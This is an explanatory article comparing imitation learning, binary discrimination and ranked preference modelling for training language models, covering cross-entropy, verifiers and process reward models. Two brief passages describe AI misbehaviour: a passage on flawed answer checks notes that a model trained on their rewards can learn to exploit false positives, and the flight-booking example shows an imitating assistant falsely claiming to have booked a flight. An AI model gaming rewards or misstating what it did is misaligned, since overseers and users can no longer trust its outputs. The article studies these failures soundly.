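# Imitation learning, binary discrimination and ranked preference modelling as ways to teach models good from bad behaviour

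## The problem of teaching a model which outputs are good

Imitation learning, binary discrimination and ranked preference modelling are three ways to train a language model on evidence about which outputs are good and which are bad. A language model responds to a prompt by continuing the text. Its first and longest stage of training, on web pages and books, teaches it to produce likely continuations, but these can be false, rude or useless. Developers who want a dependable assistant therefore gather further evidence, such as answers written by an expert, programs that passed or failed their tests, or readers' votes on which of two summaries is better. They must then choose how to train the model on that evidence.

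Researchers at the AI company Anthropic made that decision the subject of an experiment. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wanted models that were helpful, honest and harmless, and they started from the premise that this requires distinguishing good behaviour from bad. Given evidence about both, which training objective should use it? (An objective, or loss function, is the quantity that training tries to make small.) They considered three answers:

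- Imitation learning trains the model to reproduce the good examples.
- Binary discrimination trains the model to tell correct samples from incorrect ones.
- Ranked preference modelling trains the model to give each sample a number, with higher numbers for samples that stand higher in a ranking by quality.

Imitation learning is the simplest of the three methods and needs no examples of bad behaviour. "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" therefore examines when, and by how much, the other two improve on it.

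### Token probabilities and cross-entropy

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The Anthropic models had a vocabulary of 2^16 (65,536) tokens. At each step the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities are all positive and add up to 1.

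The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the calculation with the longer text.

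The same machinery can score a text that somebody else wrote. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

P(response | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Suppose the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77 ≈ 0.34. Over hundreds of tokens such products become tiny, so people add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Here the sum, called the log-probability of the text, is −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08. Each further token can only lower it, so long responses tend to get low totals whatever their quality. Researchers therefore usually divide by the number of tokens before comparing responses of different lengths.

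Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses a loss called cross-entropy. In general it measures the mismatch between a predicted probability distribution and the true one. In language modelling the truth is a single known token, the one that actually came next, and the formula shrinks to

loss = −log p(actual next token).

In the example, the loss is 0.82 if the next word was "all" and 2.53 if it was "that". The loss is zero only when the model assigns a probability of 1 to the actual next token, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The training program averages this loss over every position in a text, then shifts the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) slightly in the direction that lowers the average. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, raising the probability of the actual next token lowers the total probability of the alternatives.

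The cross-entropy formula has no term for quality. If the training text contains a misspelling, the loss treats it as the correct next token. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model repeatedly trained on sentences such as "The professor said that he" might learn to associate professors only with male pronouns. Because cross-entropy rewards accurate prediction of the training text, improving the model's outputs requires changing that text or using a different loss.

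### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a much smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. Askell and colleagues pretrained their models on 400 billion tokens, while their fine-tuning datasets typically held from a few thousand to tens of thousands of text pairs.

For imitation learning, Askell and colleagues used the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining, but masked the prompt, which means they left its tokens out of the loss. The model still has the prompt as context, but it is trained to predict only the response.

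A prompt gives a language model a text to continue, while fine-tuning on that text changes what kind of text the model expects. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers 1 to 63. If the list is in the prompt, the model will give a very high probability to 64 as the continuation. If the model is instead fine-tuned on the list and then given an empty prompt, it will not start with 64. It has learned that texts in this setting tend to be counting sequences, and it picks up the pattern quickly once a sequence begins. All three objectives work through fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights.

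### Giving the model a single number as output

Two of the objectives call for a judgement on a text, where an ordinary language model produces a continuation of it. The usual way to get one involves a small change to the network. Before it computes any logits, the network represents each position in the text as a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on everything up to that point. The ordinary output layer converts this vector into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. A second output layer, or head, can convert the same vector into a single number. It multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results:

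r = w · h + b

Here h is the vector, w the list of learned weights, b a learned constant, and r the score. Askell and colleagues placed this head on the final token because the model reads from left to right, so only the last position has access to the whole text. The rest of the network is still the pretrained language model, so the head can use what that model has already learned about language, code or facts.

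A new head's output has no meaning before training. Askell and colleagues used a loss that trains the head to output a larger r for more desirable text.

The extra head is useful because its score r, unlike log-probability, can give the same high value to any number of good responses. Log-probability can also rank responses, and imitation-trained models rank them this way, but the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt must add up to 1. If there are twenty equally good ways to word an answer, they cannot all have a probability above 1/20, and a poor answer with one stock wording may rank above every one of them. A scoring head cannot generate text, however, so to get better text, someone has to use the score to choose among responses that another model wrote, or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

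### Four responses and six pairs

A small example makes the difference in evidence concrete. Take the prompt "Why does the Moon have phases?" and four responses in falling order of quality:

- **A** explains clearly that the Sun always lights half of the Moon, and that as the Moon goes round the Earth we see more or less of the lit half.
- **B** gives the same reason correctly, in one clumsy sentence.
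- **C** claims that the Earth's shadow falls on the Moon, which is the explanation of a lunar eclipse.
- **D** changes the subject to the tides.

Of four responses, A and B are acceptable and C and D are not. One trainer has only A to copy, another has a pass or fail mark for each response, and a third has all four ranked from best to worst. The responses form six pairs, and for each pair we can ask whether a trainer's evidence shows which response is better.

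| Pair | Copying only A | Pass/fail labels | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | separated | – | separated |
| A and C | separated | separated | separated |
| A and D | separated | separated | separated |
| B and C | – | separated | separated |
| B and D | – | separated | separated |
| C and D | – | – | separated |
| **Total** | **3** | **4** | **6** |

Copying A marks it as the best answer but doesn't indicate how B, C and D compare. The binary labels separate A and B from C and D, but they don't show that A, the clear explanation, is better than B, the clumsy one. Neither method distinguishes C, the mistaken answer, from D, the irrelevant one.

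The gap between the three methods widens with more responses. If k of n responses are acceptable, copying the best one separates n − 1 pairs, labelling each response as acceptable or not separates k(n − k), and ranking them all separates n(n − 1)/2. For ten responses with five acceptable, that makes 9, 25 and 45 pairs. Labelling separates more pairs the closer the acceptable share is to half. If only one response in ten is acceptable, it separates 9 pairs, the same as copying that response.

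These counts are rough, and the one for imitation is generous. A model trained to copy A never sees B, C or D, so the three pairs depend on the assumption that outputs missing from the data are worse. Under the same assumption, training the model to copy both A and B would give the same four pairs as the labels. The counts also measure only the information in the training data. Experiments are needed to find out how much of it a model learns, and whether the model already knew most of it from pretraining.

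### Binary labels and comparisons

A pass or fail mark on B is a binary label, meaning that it rates a single sample on its own. A comparison such as "B is better than C" ranks two samples without establishing whether either is good. Comparisons also have two possible outcomes, and Askell and colleagues sometimes call their ranked pairs binary comparisons, but from here on "binary" refers only to the label on a single sample.

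Labels sometimes imply comparisons. If B passes and C fails, then B is better than C, but if both pass, the labels don't show which is better. Comparisons alone never imply labels, so someone who knows only that C is better than D cannot tell whether C is acceptable. Even with the complete ranking from A to D, all four answers might be fit to publish, or none. So although the ranking orders more pairs than the labels do, only the labels show that the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers falls between B and C.

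The kind of evidence available for a task depends partly on how one describes the task. In an example from Askell and colleagues, a computer program either passes its tests or fails, but the quality of its code looks more like a continuum. Similarly, someone marking the Moon answers can label them right or wrong if only the stated cause matters, but will want to rank them if clarity matters too.

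### The data and the loss are separate choices

In practice, a trainer can use either labels or comparisons with either kind of loss function.

A pointwise loss looks at one sample at a time. The standard one converts the score r into a probability of passing, p = 1/(1 + e^(−r)), and charges −log p if the sample passed and −log(1 − p) if it failed. This is cross-entropy again, with two outcomes in place of a whole vocabulary. A pairwise loss looks at two samples together. The one that Askell and colleagues used is

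loss = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good)),

which is small when the better sample has the higher score by a wide margin. Only the difference between the scores enters into it. Add 10 to every score and this loss stays exactly as it was, whereas the pointwise loss changes, because it ties each score to a definite probability of passing.

The pointwise loss can use labels directly. To use them with the pairwise loss, the trainer matches a sample that passed with one that failed, which in the Moon example gives the four pairs A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D. Askell and colleagues paired correct and incorrect programs this way. They also wrote out the same text twice, once followed by the right label and once by the wrong one, and trained the model to score the correctly labelled version higher.

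Comparisons fit the pairwise loss directly, but a trainer can also convert them into "good" and "bad" labels for a pointwise loss. Suppose the trainer labels the winner "good" and the loser "bad" in each of the six comparisons among the Moon answers. A is good in all three of its pairs, B in two, C in one and D in none, so a pointwise loss pushes the model's estimates towards 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. This preserves the order, but "bad" now means only "worse than the other answer in the pair", so B is labelled bad when compared with A even though it is an acceptable answer. A cruder conversion labels the top half of a ranking good and the bottom half bad, which loses the order within each half.

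In their 2021 study, Askell and colleagues trained all their discriminators with the pairwise loss, including those for tasks with pass/fail data, because they wanted one architecture for every task and an easy way to study transfer between tasks. They conceded that this was "not the most natural" choice for some applications, and that for correctness it would be better to predict directly whether each example is right. So "binary" and "ranked" in their comparison describe the data, and the loss is the same for both. Other researchers have trained on pass/fail labels with a pointwise loss, which may partly explain any differences between their results and those of the 2021 study.

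## Imitation learning: training on good examples only

Papers on language models usually call imitation learning supervised fine-tuning, and the robotics literature calls it behavioural cloning. For a prompt x and a good response y with T tokens, the loss is

loss = −log P(y | x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})]

The sum leaves out the prompt's tokens. Askell and colleagues found that this masking improved performance significantly. A likely reason is that long prompts would otherwise dominate the loss. If a 500-token article precedes a 40-token summary, 93% of the terms in an unmasked loss come from the article, and most of the training goes into predicting articles.

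### Ranking responses by log-probability

An imitation-trained model ranks responses by their log-probability. Askell and colleagues summed the log-probabilities of the tokens in the training loss but averaged them when ranking, which helped considerably where responses differed in length. Suppose the clear Moon answer A has 60 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.9, and the irrelevant answer D has 15 tokens with an average of −1.4. Ranking by the sum would put D first, with −21 against −54, even though A has the higher average.

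Stock phrases are likely after almost any prompt, and averaging doesn't correct for this. For some evaluations, Askell and colleagues instead scored responses by log [P(response | prompt) / P(response)], which measures how much the prompt raises the probability of the response. If "That's a great question" has a log-probability of −5 without the Moon question and −4 with it, it scores 1, while answer A scores 26 if it goes from −80 to −54.

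Both scores still measure how expected a text is, and expected text can be wrong. Answer C, the explanation based on the Earth's shadow, is a common misconception stated in ordinary words, so a model may well assign it a higher probability than B, which is correct but clumsy. Training on A may not fix this, because A and C share much of their vocabulary and phrasing, and nothing in the loss specifically penalizes C.

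Hamdan and Yuret (2025) observed something similar in practice in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on the correct answers to up to 6,615 multiple-choice questions, such as "What can a flower become?", and accuracy rose from 60% to 66%. The correct answers became more likely during training, but the model did not sharply separate them from the most likely wrong answers. It separated them better when training also used wrong answers as negative examples.

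### Filter or dilute

The main argument against imitation concerns data of mixed quality. Askell and colleagues gave it in a sentence, to explain why learning from rankings beat imitation in their experiments. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Every response in the training set pushes up its own probability. The loss has no term for "worse than that one".
2. The loss is lowest when the model produces each kind of response as often as the training set contains it.
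3. Most graded datasets hold few excellent responses and many middling ones.
4. The trainer must therefore either keep only the excellent responses and lose most of the data, or keep more and get a model that also produces middling ones.

The second step is a property of cross-entropy. If a share q_i of the training responses is of kind i, and the model gives that kind probability p_i, the average loss is −Σ q_i log p_i. This loss is smallest when every p_i equals q_i.

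Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, each with four responses like those in the Moon example, and that responses of kinds A, B, C and D score 10, 7, 3 and 0. The table shows what a perfectly trained imitator would produce when trained on different selections of these responses.

| Training set | Examples | Output: A / B / C / D | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 1,000 | 100% / 0 / 0 / 0 | 10 |
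| A and B | 2,000 | 50% / 50% / 0 / 0 | 8.5 |
| All four | 4,000 | 25% each | 5 |
| The better response of every pair | 6,000 | 50% / 33% / 17% / 0 | 7.8 |
| All four, weighted by mark | 4,000 | 50% / 35% / 15% / 0 | 7.9 |

Askell and colleagues trained their imitation models on the better response of each pair. If all six pairs for a prompt are used, the mistaken answer C enters the training set because it is better than D, and the model learns to produce it one time in six. Weighting is a gentler form of filtering. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, a 2025 paper on reinforcement learning, describes it as cross-entropy against a distribution in which each response counts in proportion to its reward. Weighting shifts the mixture towards A without removing B and C.

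The table assumes perfect training, so filtering appears to have no drawback. Suppose 1,000 examples are too few, and the model trained only on A still goes off the subject, like D, one time in five. Its average mark is then 8.0. Adding B doubles the data but caps the average at 8.5, so it helps only if the larger set brings the failure rate below about 6%. If the model trained on A already fails only 5% of the time, its average is 9.5, which adding B cannot match. The loss of data therefore matters most when the model still has much to learn from fine-tuning. A model that already learned the subject in pretraining may need only a few examples of the right kind.

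*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) lists methods that avoid the dilemma while keeping the imitation loss. They mark bad samples as bad in the training text, for instance with a prefix. The model learns to produce both good and bad responses, each after its own marker, and the user supplies the good marker to get good responses. But somebody has to grade the responses first, and the model no longer learns from good examples alone.

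### When a good example is wrong for the model

So far, a good example has meant one worth copying word for word. Askell and colleagues mention a case that complicates this definition while discussing prompts. They want a model to be honest about its own abilities, and they worry that a model that imitates its data will falsely imply that it can book a flight.

Suppose the training set contains a travel agent's chats with customers, and the agent writes "I have booked your flight" after booking it. This is an excellent response. It is true and polite, and it does what the customer asked, so no quality filter would remove it. An assistant that learns to write the same sentence in the same place reaches a low loss, but if it has no access to a booking system, it is telling customers something false.

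The trainer can repair this example by hand, with a response such as "I can't book flights, but here is how to compare them." That works when the trainer knows what the assistant can do. Factual questions are harder, because the expert writing the demonstration would have to know which facts this particular model has learned. If the expert's confident answer rests on facts the model never learned, copying it trains the model to sound confident anyway.

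Labels or comparisons would do better only if whoever gives them checks whether a booking exists. A judge who reads only the text would probably prefer the false confirmation too. The case is strong evidence against copying human experts uncritically, but weaker evidence against imitation in general, because a trainer can also train the model on its own responses that passed a reliable check.

### Do small errors compound?

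During training, the model always predicts each token from the earlier tokens of a good example, but in use it predicts from what it has already written, including any mistakes.

Ross and Bagnell turned this worry into a bound in 2010. Suppose the imitator errs with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in situations the expert would have reached, and each bad step costs at most 1. In the worst case the imitator never recovers from its first mistake, so a mistake at step h of H can cost all the remaining steps. Adding up the possibilities gives an expected loss of at most

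ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the length. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.055 for ten steps and 5.05 for a hundred, about 92 times as much. If each mistake cost only its own step, the figures would be 0.01 and 0.1. Rajaraman and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the quadratic growth as an inability to get back on track. One remedy is to let the imitator act and ask the expert what to do in the situations it actually reaches, but for that the expert must stay available throughout training.

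Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic penalty depends partly on which loss one analyses. The older analysis counts errors step by step. Cross-entropy summed over a sequence is the negative log-probability of the whole sequence, so minimising it fits the expert's distribution over whole sequences. Foster and colleagues therefore looked at the probability that imitator and expert disagree anywhere along the way. Until their first disagreement the two have passed through the same situations, so for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, this probability is the same whichever of them is choosing the actions. The expert's own demonstrations are then enough to keep it small. With probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator's expected shortfall is at most

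8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations, R the largest possible total reward for a sequence, and |Π| the number of candidate models that training chooses among. The length H does not appear. If a response receives a single mark between 0 and 1, then R = 1 and length carries no penalty of its own. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = H and the shortfall grows in proportion to length, where the old bound had its square.

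The result holds only if one of the candidate models matches the expert exactly and the model uses the same weights at every step, as the transformer networks behind language models do. Without shared weights, log |Π| itself grows with H. An expert whose choices vary at random is harder to imitate, and human writers' choices do vary. When every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed to imitate such an expert can again grow with the square of the length, and in the worst case even live access to the expert doesn't help. When a response gets one overall mark, Foster and colleagues still obtain a bound without H, but it shrinks more slowly as demonstrations accumulate.

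Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with their theory. They trained a network to imitate an expert network of the same design, so that an exact match was possible, and varied the length of the task. For a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, the imitator's shortfall did not grow significantly with length. It did grow in a small language task, where the model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer bracket sequences needing a more complex expert network to produce them.

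Sometimes no candidate model matches the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give the example of a weak model trained to copy a powerful one, and a language model learning from people is plausibly in the same position. They measured error as the squared distance between the imitator's distribution over sequences and the expert's. In some of their constructed cases, the best available model has error ε², but next-token training produces a model with error of order ε²H, where H is the sequence length. They also proved that, in the worst case, every loss that sums per-token terms leads to at least this linear growth in error. A different estimator avoids the growth in principle but is impractical to compute.

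So errors can still compound in language models, but the problem is far less general than the 2010 bound seemed to suggest. The theorems concern worst cases and do not measure how much performance a particular assistant loses. Developers do fine-tune on very long demonstrations. *Marathoner* (2026), a report on training agents for long tasks, describes imitation on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens.

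### Letting a model write its own good examples

Much of the imitation data in recent work comes from models rather than experts. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the trainer samples several responses to each prompt, keeps those that pass a check, and trains on them with the ordinary imitation loss. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) defines the method for mathematics, where the check is whether the final answer is correct.

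The training sets can be large. *Marathoner* had the model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 computer tasks in each of three software environments and kept only the runs that passed every test, which left 40,820, at most 26% of the attempts. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which presents a model for robots and other physical agents, sampled four lines of reasoning per question from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Filtering left about a million examples, which were used to retrain a fresh copy from the pretraining checkpoint. The next round of reinforcement learning started from that retrained copy.

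This kind of imitation is closer to reinforcement learning than it looks. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following Qin and Springenberg, derives the connection from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u. Let u be the new model's probability of a response divided by the old model's. The new model's success rate is the average, over responses sampled from the old model, of u for the correct ones and zero for the rest. Replacing u by 1 + log u gives

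success rate ≥ constant + average of [log P_new(response) if correct, 0 if not].

The last term is the imitation objective on the filtered samples, so raising it raises a lower bound on the success rate. The two sides of the inequality are equal only at u = 1, so the bound gets looser as the new model moves away from the old one. This is a reason to collect new samples during training.

Training on good examples alone is also stable, because the objective raises their log-probabilities, which cannot exceed zero. An objective that rewards lowering the log-probability of bad responses has no such bound, since a log-probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) uses this to explain why dropping negative examples prevents the catastrophic failures they can cause.

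These strengths help explain why imitation so often comes first. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that carry out research tasks, describes supervised fine-tuning as the common "cold start" before reinforcement learning. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes the same order. The model's developers checked the format of each example and whether its answer could be verified, had a language model score the non-reasoning examples for helpfulness and safety, and discarded the low scorers. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model sometimes produces, and imitation gets it to produce them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why reinforcement learning then adds anything, and finds most support for the explanation that judging an answer is often easier to learn than producing one.

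### What the discarded samples are worth

If bad examples carry information that imitation doesn't use, methods that use them should perform better when everything else is equal. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao et al., 2025) tested this on mathematics problems. Its imitation method, RAFT, repeatedly sampled four responses per problem and trained on the correct ones. The paper compared RAFT with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that raises the probability of responses scoring above the average for their prompt and lowers that of the others.

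Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 23.6% on three benchmarks before this training, 52.3% after RAFT and 56.3% after GRPO. RAFT++, which corrects for drift between the model that generated the samples and the model being trained, reached 56.1% while still using only correct responses. With a smaller Llama model, RAFT++ reached 27.6% and GRPO 28.4%. So using wrong answers as well added less than one percentage point in either case. Xiong and colleagues attribute much of GRPO's advantage over simpler reinforcement learning to its ignoring prompts on which every response was wrong, since training on those prompts hurt performance.

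Training only on good examples can improve accuracy on a single attempt while making a model's outputs less varied. RAFT learned faster than GRPO at first, but its outputs quickly became less varied, and GRPO later overtook it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tests rewards for correct responses and penalties for wrong ones separately. Reinforcing only correct responses raised the chance that one attempt succeeds but, for large k, lowered the chance that at least one of k attempts does. Penalising only wrong responses improved both. These results suggest that bad examples help partly by preserving variety, since a model can move away from its errors without settling on the few solutions that happened to be in the sample.

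A more surprising line of work feeds wrong responses to the imitation loss itself, as things to copy. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, had one model write out its reasoning on mathematics problems, sorted the results by whether the final answer was correct, and trained other models on each group. For Qwen2.5-7B the average scores, in per cent, were:

| Training data | Mathematics | General reasoning |
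|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.0 | 44.5 |
| Correct only | 53.5 | 51.4 |
| Wrong only | 53.5 | 66.2 |
| Both | 52.7 | 65.6 |

The model trained on wrong solutions matched the other model on mathematics and beat it by almost 15 points on subjects it had not trained on. It would have got everything wrong if an imitator literally reproduced what it was trained on. Tian and colleagues point out that a long solution with a wrong ending often contains much valid reasoning. They also found that the wrong solutions were more diverse and slower to fit, and argue that this kept the models from learning narrow shortcuts.

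The advantage isn't universal. When trained on general-knowledge questions instead, four of the five models did better in that domain with correct solutions. Qwen2.5-14B trained on mathematics scored 4.5 points higher on mathematics with correct solutions, although most of that gap comes from five problems on a 40-problem test.

Other experiments suggest a smaller effect, or the opposite one. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) compares training on 19,000 correct and 19,000 incorrect responses to the same prompts. The model trained on incorrect responses beat the standard instruction-tuned version by 31.67 points on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, but scored 5 to 10% below the model trained on correct responses across benchmarks. On AIME24, a gap of 5 to 10% is only two or three problems. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*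 (2025), removing the incorrect examples or replacing them with rewritten correct ones made little difference.

These results weaken the filter-or-dilute argument in one respect, because it treats each response as uniformly good or bad, like the short answers about the Moon. A long solution is graded on its final answer, but the loss applies to every token, so filtering by final answer discards good steps along with bad ones. It is unclear how far this applies to essays or advice, since nearly all of these experiments used problems with checkable answers.

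Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, therefore filtered by step. They trained a model to fix bugs in real software and used a second language model to judge each step of the failed attempts. They kept the steps judged wrong in the context but excluded them from the loss, so that the model could learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them. On SWE-bench Verified, discarding failed attempts improved the share of bugs fixed by 2.4%, while keeping them with the bad steps masked improved it by 3.7%, to 32.2%. If those are percentage points, the difference is six or seven of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

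## Binary discrimination: training a model to tell acceptable from unacceptable

Filtering data for imitation requires a way to tell good responses from bad ones, such as an answer key or a set of tests. Binary discrimination trains a model to tell them apart, so that it can also judge responses to questions with no answer key. Each training sample has a label y, which is 1 if the sample is acceptable and 0 if not. When the labels mean "correct" and "incorrect", researchers usually call the trained model a verifier.

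### Binary cross-entropy

The usual choice is the pointwise loss from the first section, called binary cross-entropy. With p = 1/(1 + e^(−r)), the sigmoid function of the score r, it fits in one formula:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

One of the two terms in the loss is always zero. A score of 2 gives p = 0.88, so the loss is 0.13 if the sample passed and 2.13 if it failed.

The slope of this loss with respect to r is p − y. At p = 0.88, a failed sample pushes the score down with a strength of 0.88, while a passed sample pushes it up with only 0.12. Suppose the model cannot tell the samples in a group apart, and 70% of them passed. The upward push averages 0.7(1 − p) and the downward push averages 0.3p, so they balance at p = 0.7. A well-trained verifier therefore gives 0.7 to samples that pass 70% of the time, which is why we can read p as a probability.

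The model's output can be read as a probability only for the mixture of samples in the training data. Suppose half of the training samples were correct, but only one in ten is correct in use. An output of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a sample is correct. Since the odds in training started even, the evidence from the sample multiplied them by 4. In use the odds start at 1 to 9, so the same evidence raises them to 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31. A developer who knows the new proportion can make this correction, provided that correct samples still look like those in training and incorrect samples do too.

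### Thresholds and refusals

To turn the probability into a verdict, the developer sets a threshold and accepts whatever scores above it. A threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest errors, but one kind of error may cost more than the other. If accepting a wrong answer costs a and rejecting a right one costs b, then accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p)a and rejecting has an expected cost of pb. Accepting is cheaper when

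p > a / (a + b).

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary refusal, the threshold is 0.9. The developer can change this threshold later without retraining the model.

A threshold also lets a system reject every candidate. Suppose a verifier gives three candidate answers probabilities of being correct of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. A system that only ranks them will return the first, although it is probably wrong, while a system with a threshold can reject all three and sample again or pass the question to a person. Training on comparisons alone doesn't provide such a threshold, because the pairwise loss determines only the differences between scores.

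Binary labels don't rank answers within a class. The Moon answers A and B are both correct, though one is clear and the other clumsy, and the loss is lowest when both get p = 1. Real verifiers do give such answers different scores, such as 0.95 for A and 0.75 for B, but the difference reflects the estimated probability that each answer is correct. The better-written answer may score higher, but nothing in the training data requires it to.

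### Verifiers for grade-school mathematics

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) compared this objective with imitation on school mathematics. The OpenAI team collected 8,500 problems in a dataset called GSM8K, with about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and comes with a solution written in ordinary language. In a typical problem, two people divide 100 dollars, one gets four times as much as the other, and the model must work out the larger share.

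For its imitation baseline, "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the written solutions for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and let each model answer each problem once. Extrapolating from the results, the paper estimated that this method would need a model with 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the test problems. The largest model it tested had 175 billion.

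They trained the verifiers in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model, the generator, on the training problems for 2 epochs.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each problem from the generator, and label each one correct if it reaches the right final answer. This makes about 750,000 labelled solutions.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, on these labels for 1 epoch.

On each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score.

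The generator's training was kept short because a verifier can pick out a correct solution only if the sample contains one. With more epochs, the generator's accuracy on a single attempt kept improving, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts was right fell sharply. The model had become overconfident and its solutions less varied.

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues describe this as a gain comparable to a 30-fold increase in model size. However, if computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters, the smaller system uses roughly seven times as much computation per problem as one answer from the larger model, because it generates 100 solutions and then runs the verifier on all of them.

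Verifiers did not help when there were few training problems. Cobbe and colleagues think that the verifier then memorises the correct answers before it learns to recognise sound reasoning. This is plausible because all correct solutions to a problem end in the same number. The 175-billion-parameter verifier needed fewer training problems than the 6-billion-parameter one to outperform imitation.

They also compared their default verifier, which predicted the solution's correctness after every token, with one that made a single prediction at the end. The token-level verifier learned more slowly but ended up performing better, while the solution-level one soon began to overfit. They hypothesised that predicting throughout the solution encourages the model to judge the reasoning and not just recognise the answer. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, raised the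 solution-level verifier's performance to about that of the token-level one.

The verifier also improved when it was trained to predict the text of solutions as well as their correctness. The default pointwise loss was squared error, (p − y)², which, like cross-entropy, is lowest on average when p equals the true pass rate. Switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

Other results suggest that the verifiers' judgements were fairly shallow. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifiers often relied on coarse heuristics. The 6-billion-parameter system improved as the number of candidates rose to 400, but its performance began to fall beyond that. They attributed the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which are easier to find in a larger search.

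Suppose one sample in a thousand is wrong but scores higher than any correct solution. The chance of drawing at least one such sample rises from 10% with 100 candidates to 33% with 400 and 96% with 3,200. Choosing the final answer by a vote among several top-ranked solutions gives some protection, since a single wrong solution then counts for only one vote. With 3,200 samples, a vote among about the top 30 gave the best results.

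How much verifiers help depends on the baseline they are compared with. Askell and colleagues found that a discriminator had little advantage on programming tasks. They suggested that their imitation baseline was much stronger because their models had already seen a lot of Python code.

### Working code and lucky answers

Suppose a program passes all its tests but has misleading variable names and repeats the same block of code five times. It is correctly labelled 1 because it works. A tidy program that does the same job also gets a 1, so collecting more of these labels won't teach the verifier to prefer the tidy program. The trainer needs different evidence, such as a second label for readability or a ranking of the programs that pass.

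The trainer must also decide how to combine quality with correctness. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes Posterior GRPO, a method for training code-writing models. It adds a reward for the quality of the model's reasoning only when the final program is correct, so good reasoning cannot make up for a program that fails.

When a model reaches a correct final answer by faulty reasoning, a label based on that answer may be wrong. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers, gives the example of a model that calculates a circle's area using the formula for its circumference, 2πr. If the radius happens to be 2, the result is 4π, which is the correct area. A check of the final answer would label this solution correct, and a verifier trained on such labels learns to accept the faulty reasoning. *PRIME* warns that a model trained on rewards from such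 a check can learn to exploit these false positives.

The labels in GSM8K have the same weakness, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge. One solution they show has the right answer but a faulty explanation, and the verifier gave it a low score. The solution deserved that score, but according to its label the verifier was wrong. A verifier can improve on its labels like this if the same faulty reasoning usually led to wrong answers elsewhere in the training data, but not if it usually led to right ones.

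### Labels on single steps

One way to deal with lucky answers is to label each step of a solution. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines an outcome reward model as a verifier that estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. It defines a process reward model as one that estimates the probability p_t that step t is correct, given the problem and the steps before it.

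Labelling usually stops at the first mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that "correct" may become ambiguous after that, since a later step can follow logically from a false one. The label for a whole solution is then the position of its first error. If each p_t is conditional on the earlier steps being correct, the probability that the first error comes at step j is

p₁ × p₂ × … × p_{j−1} × (1 − p_j).

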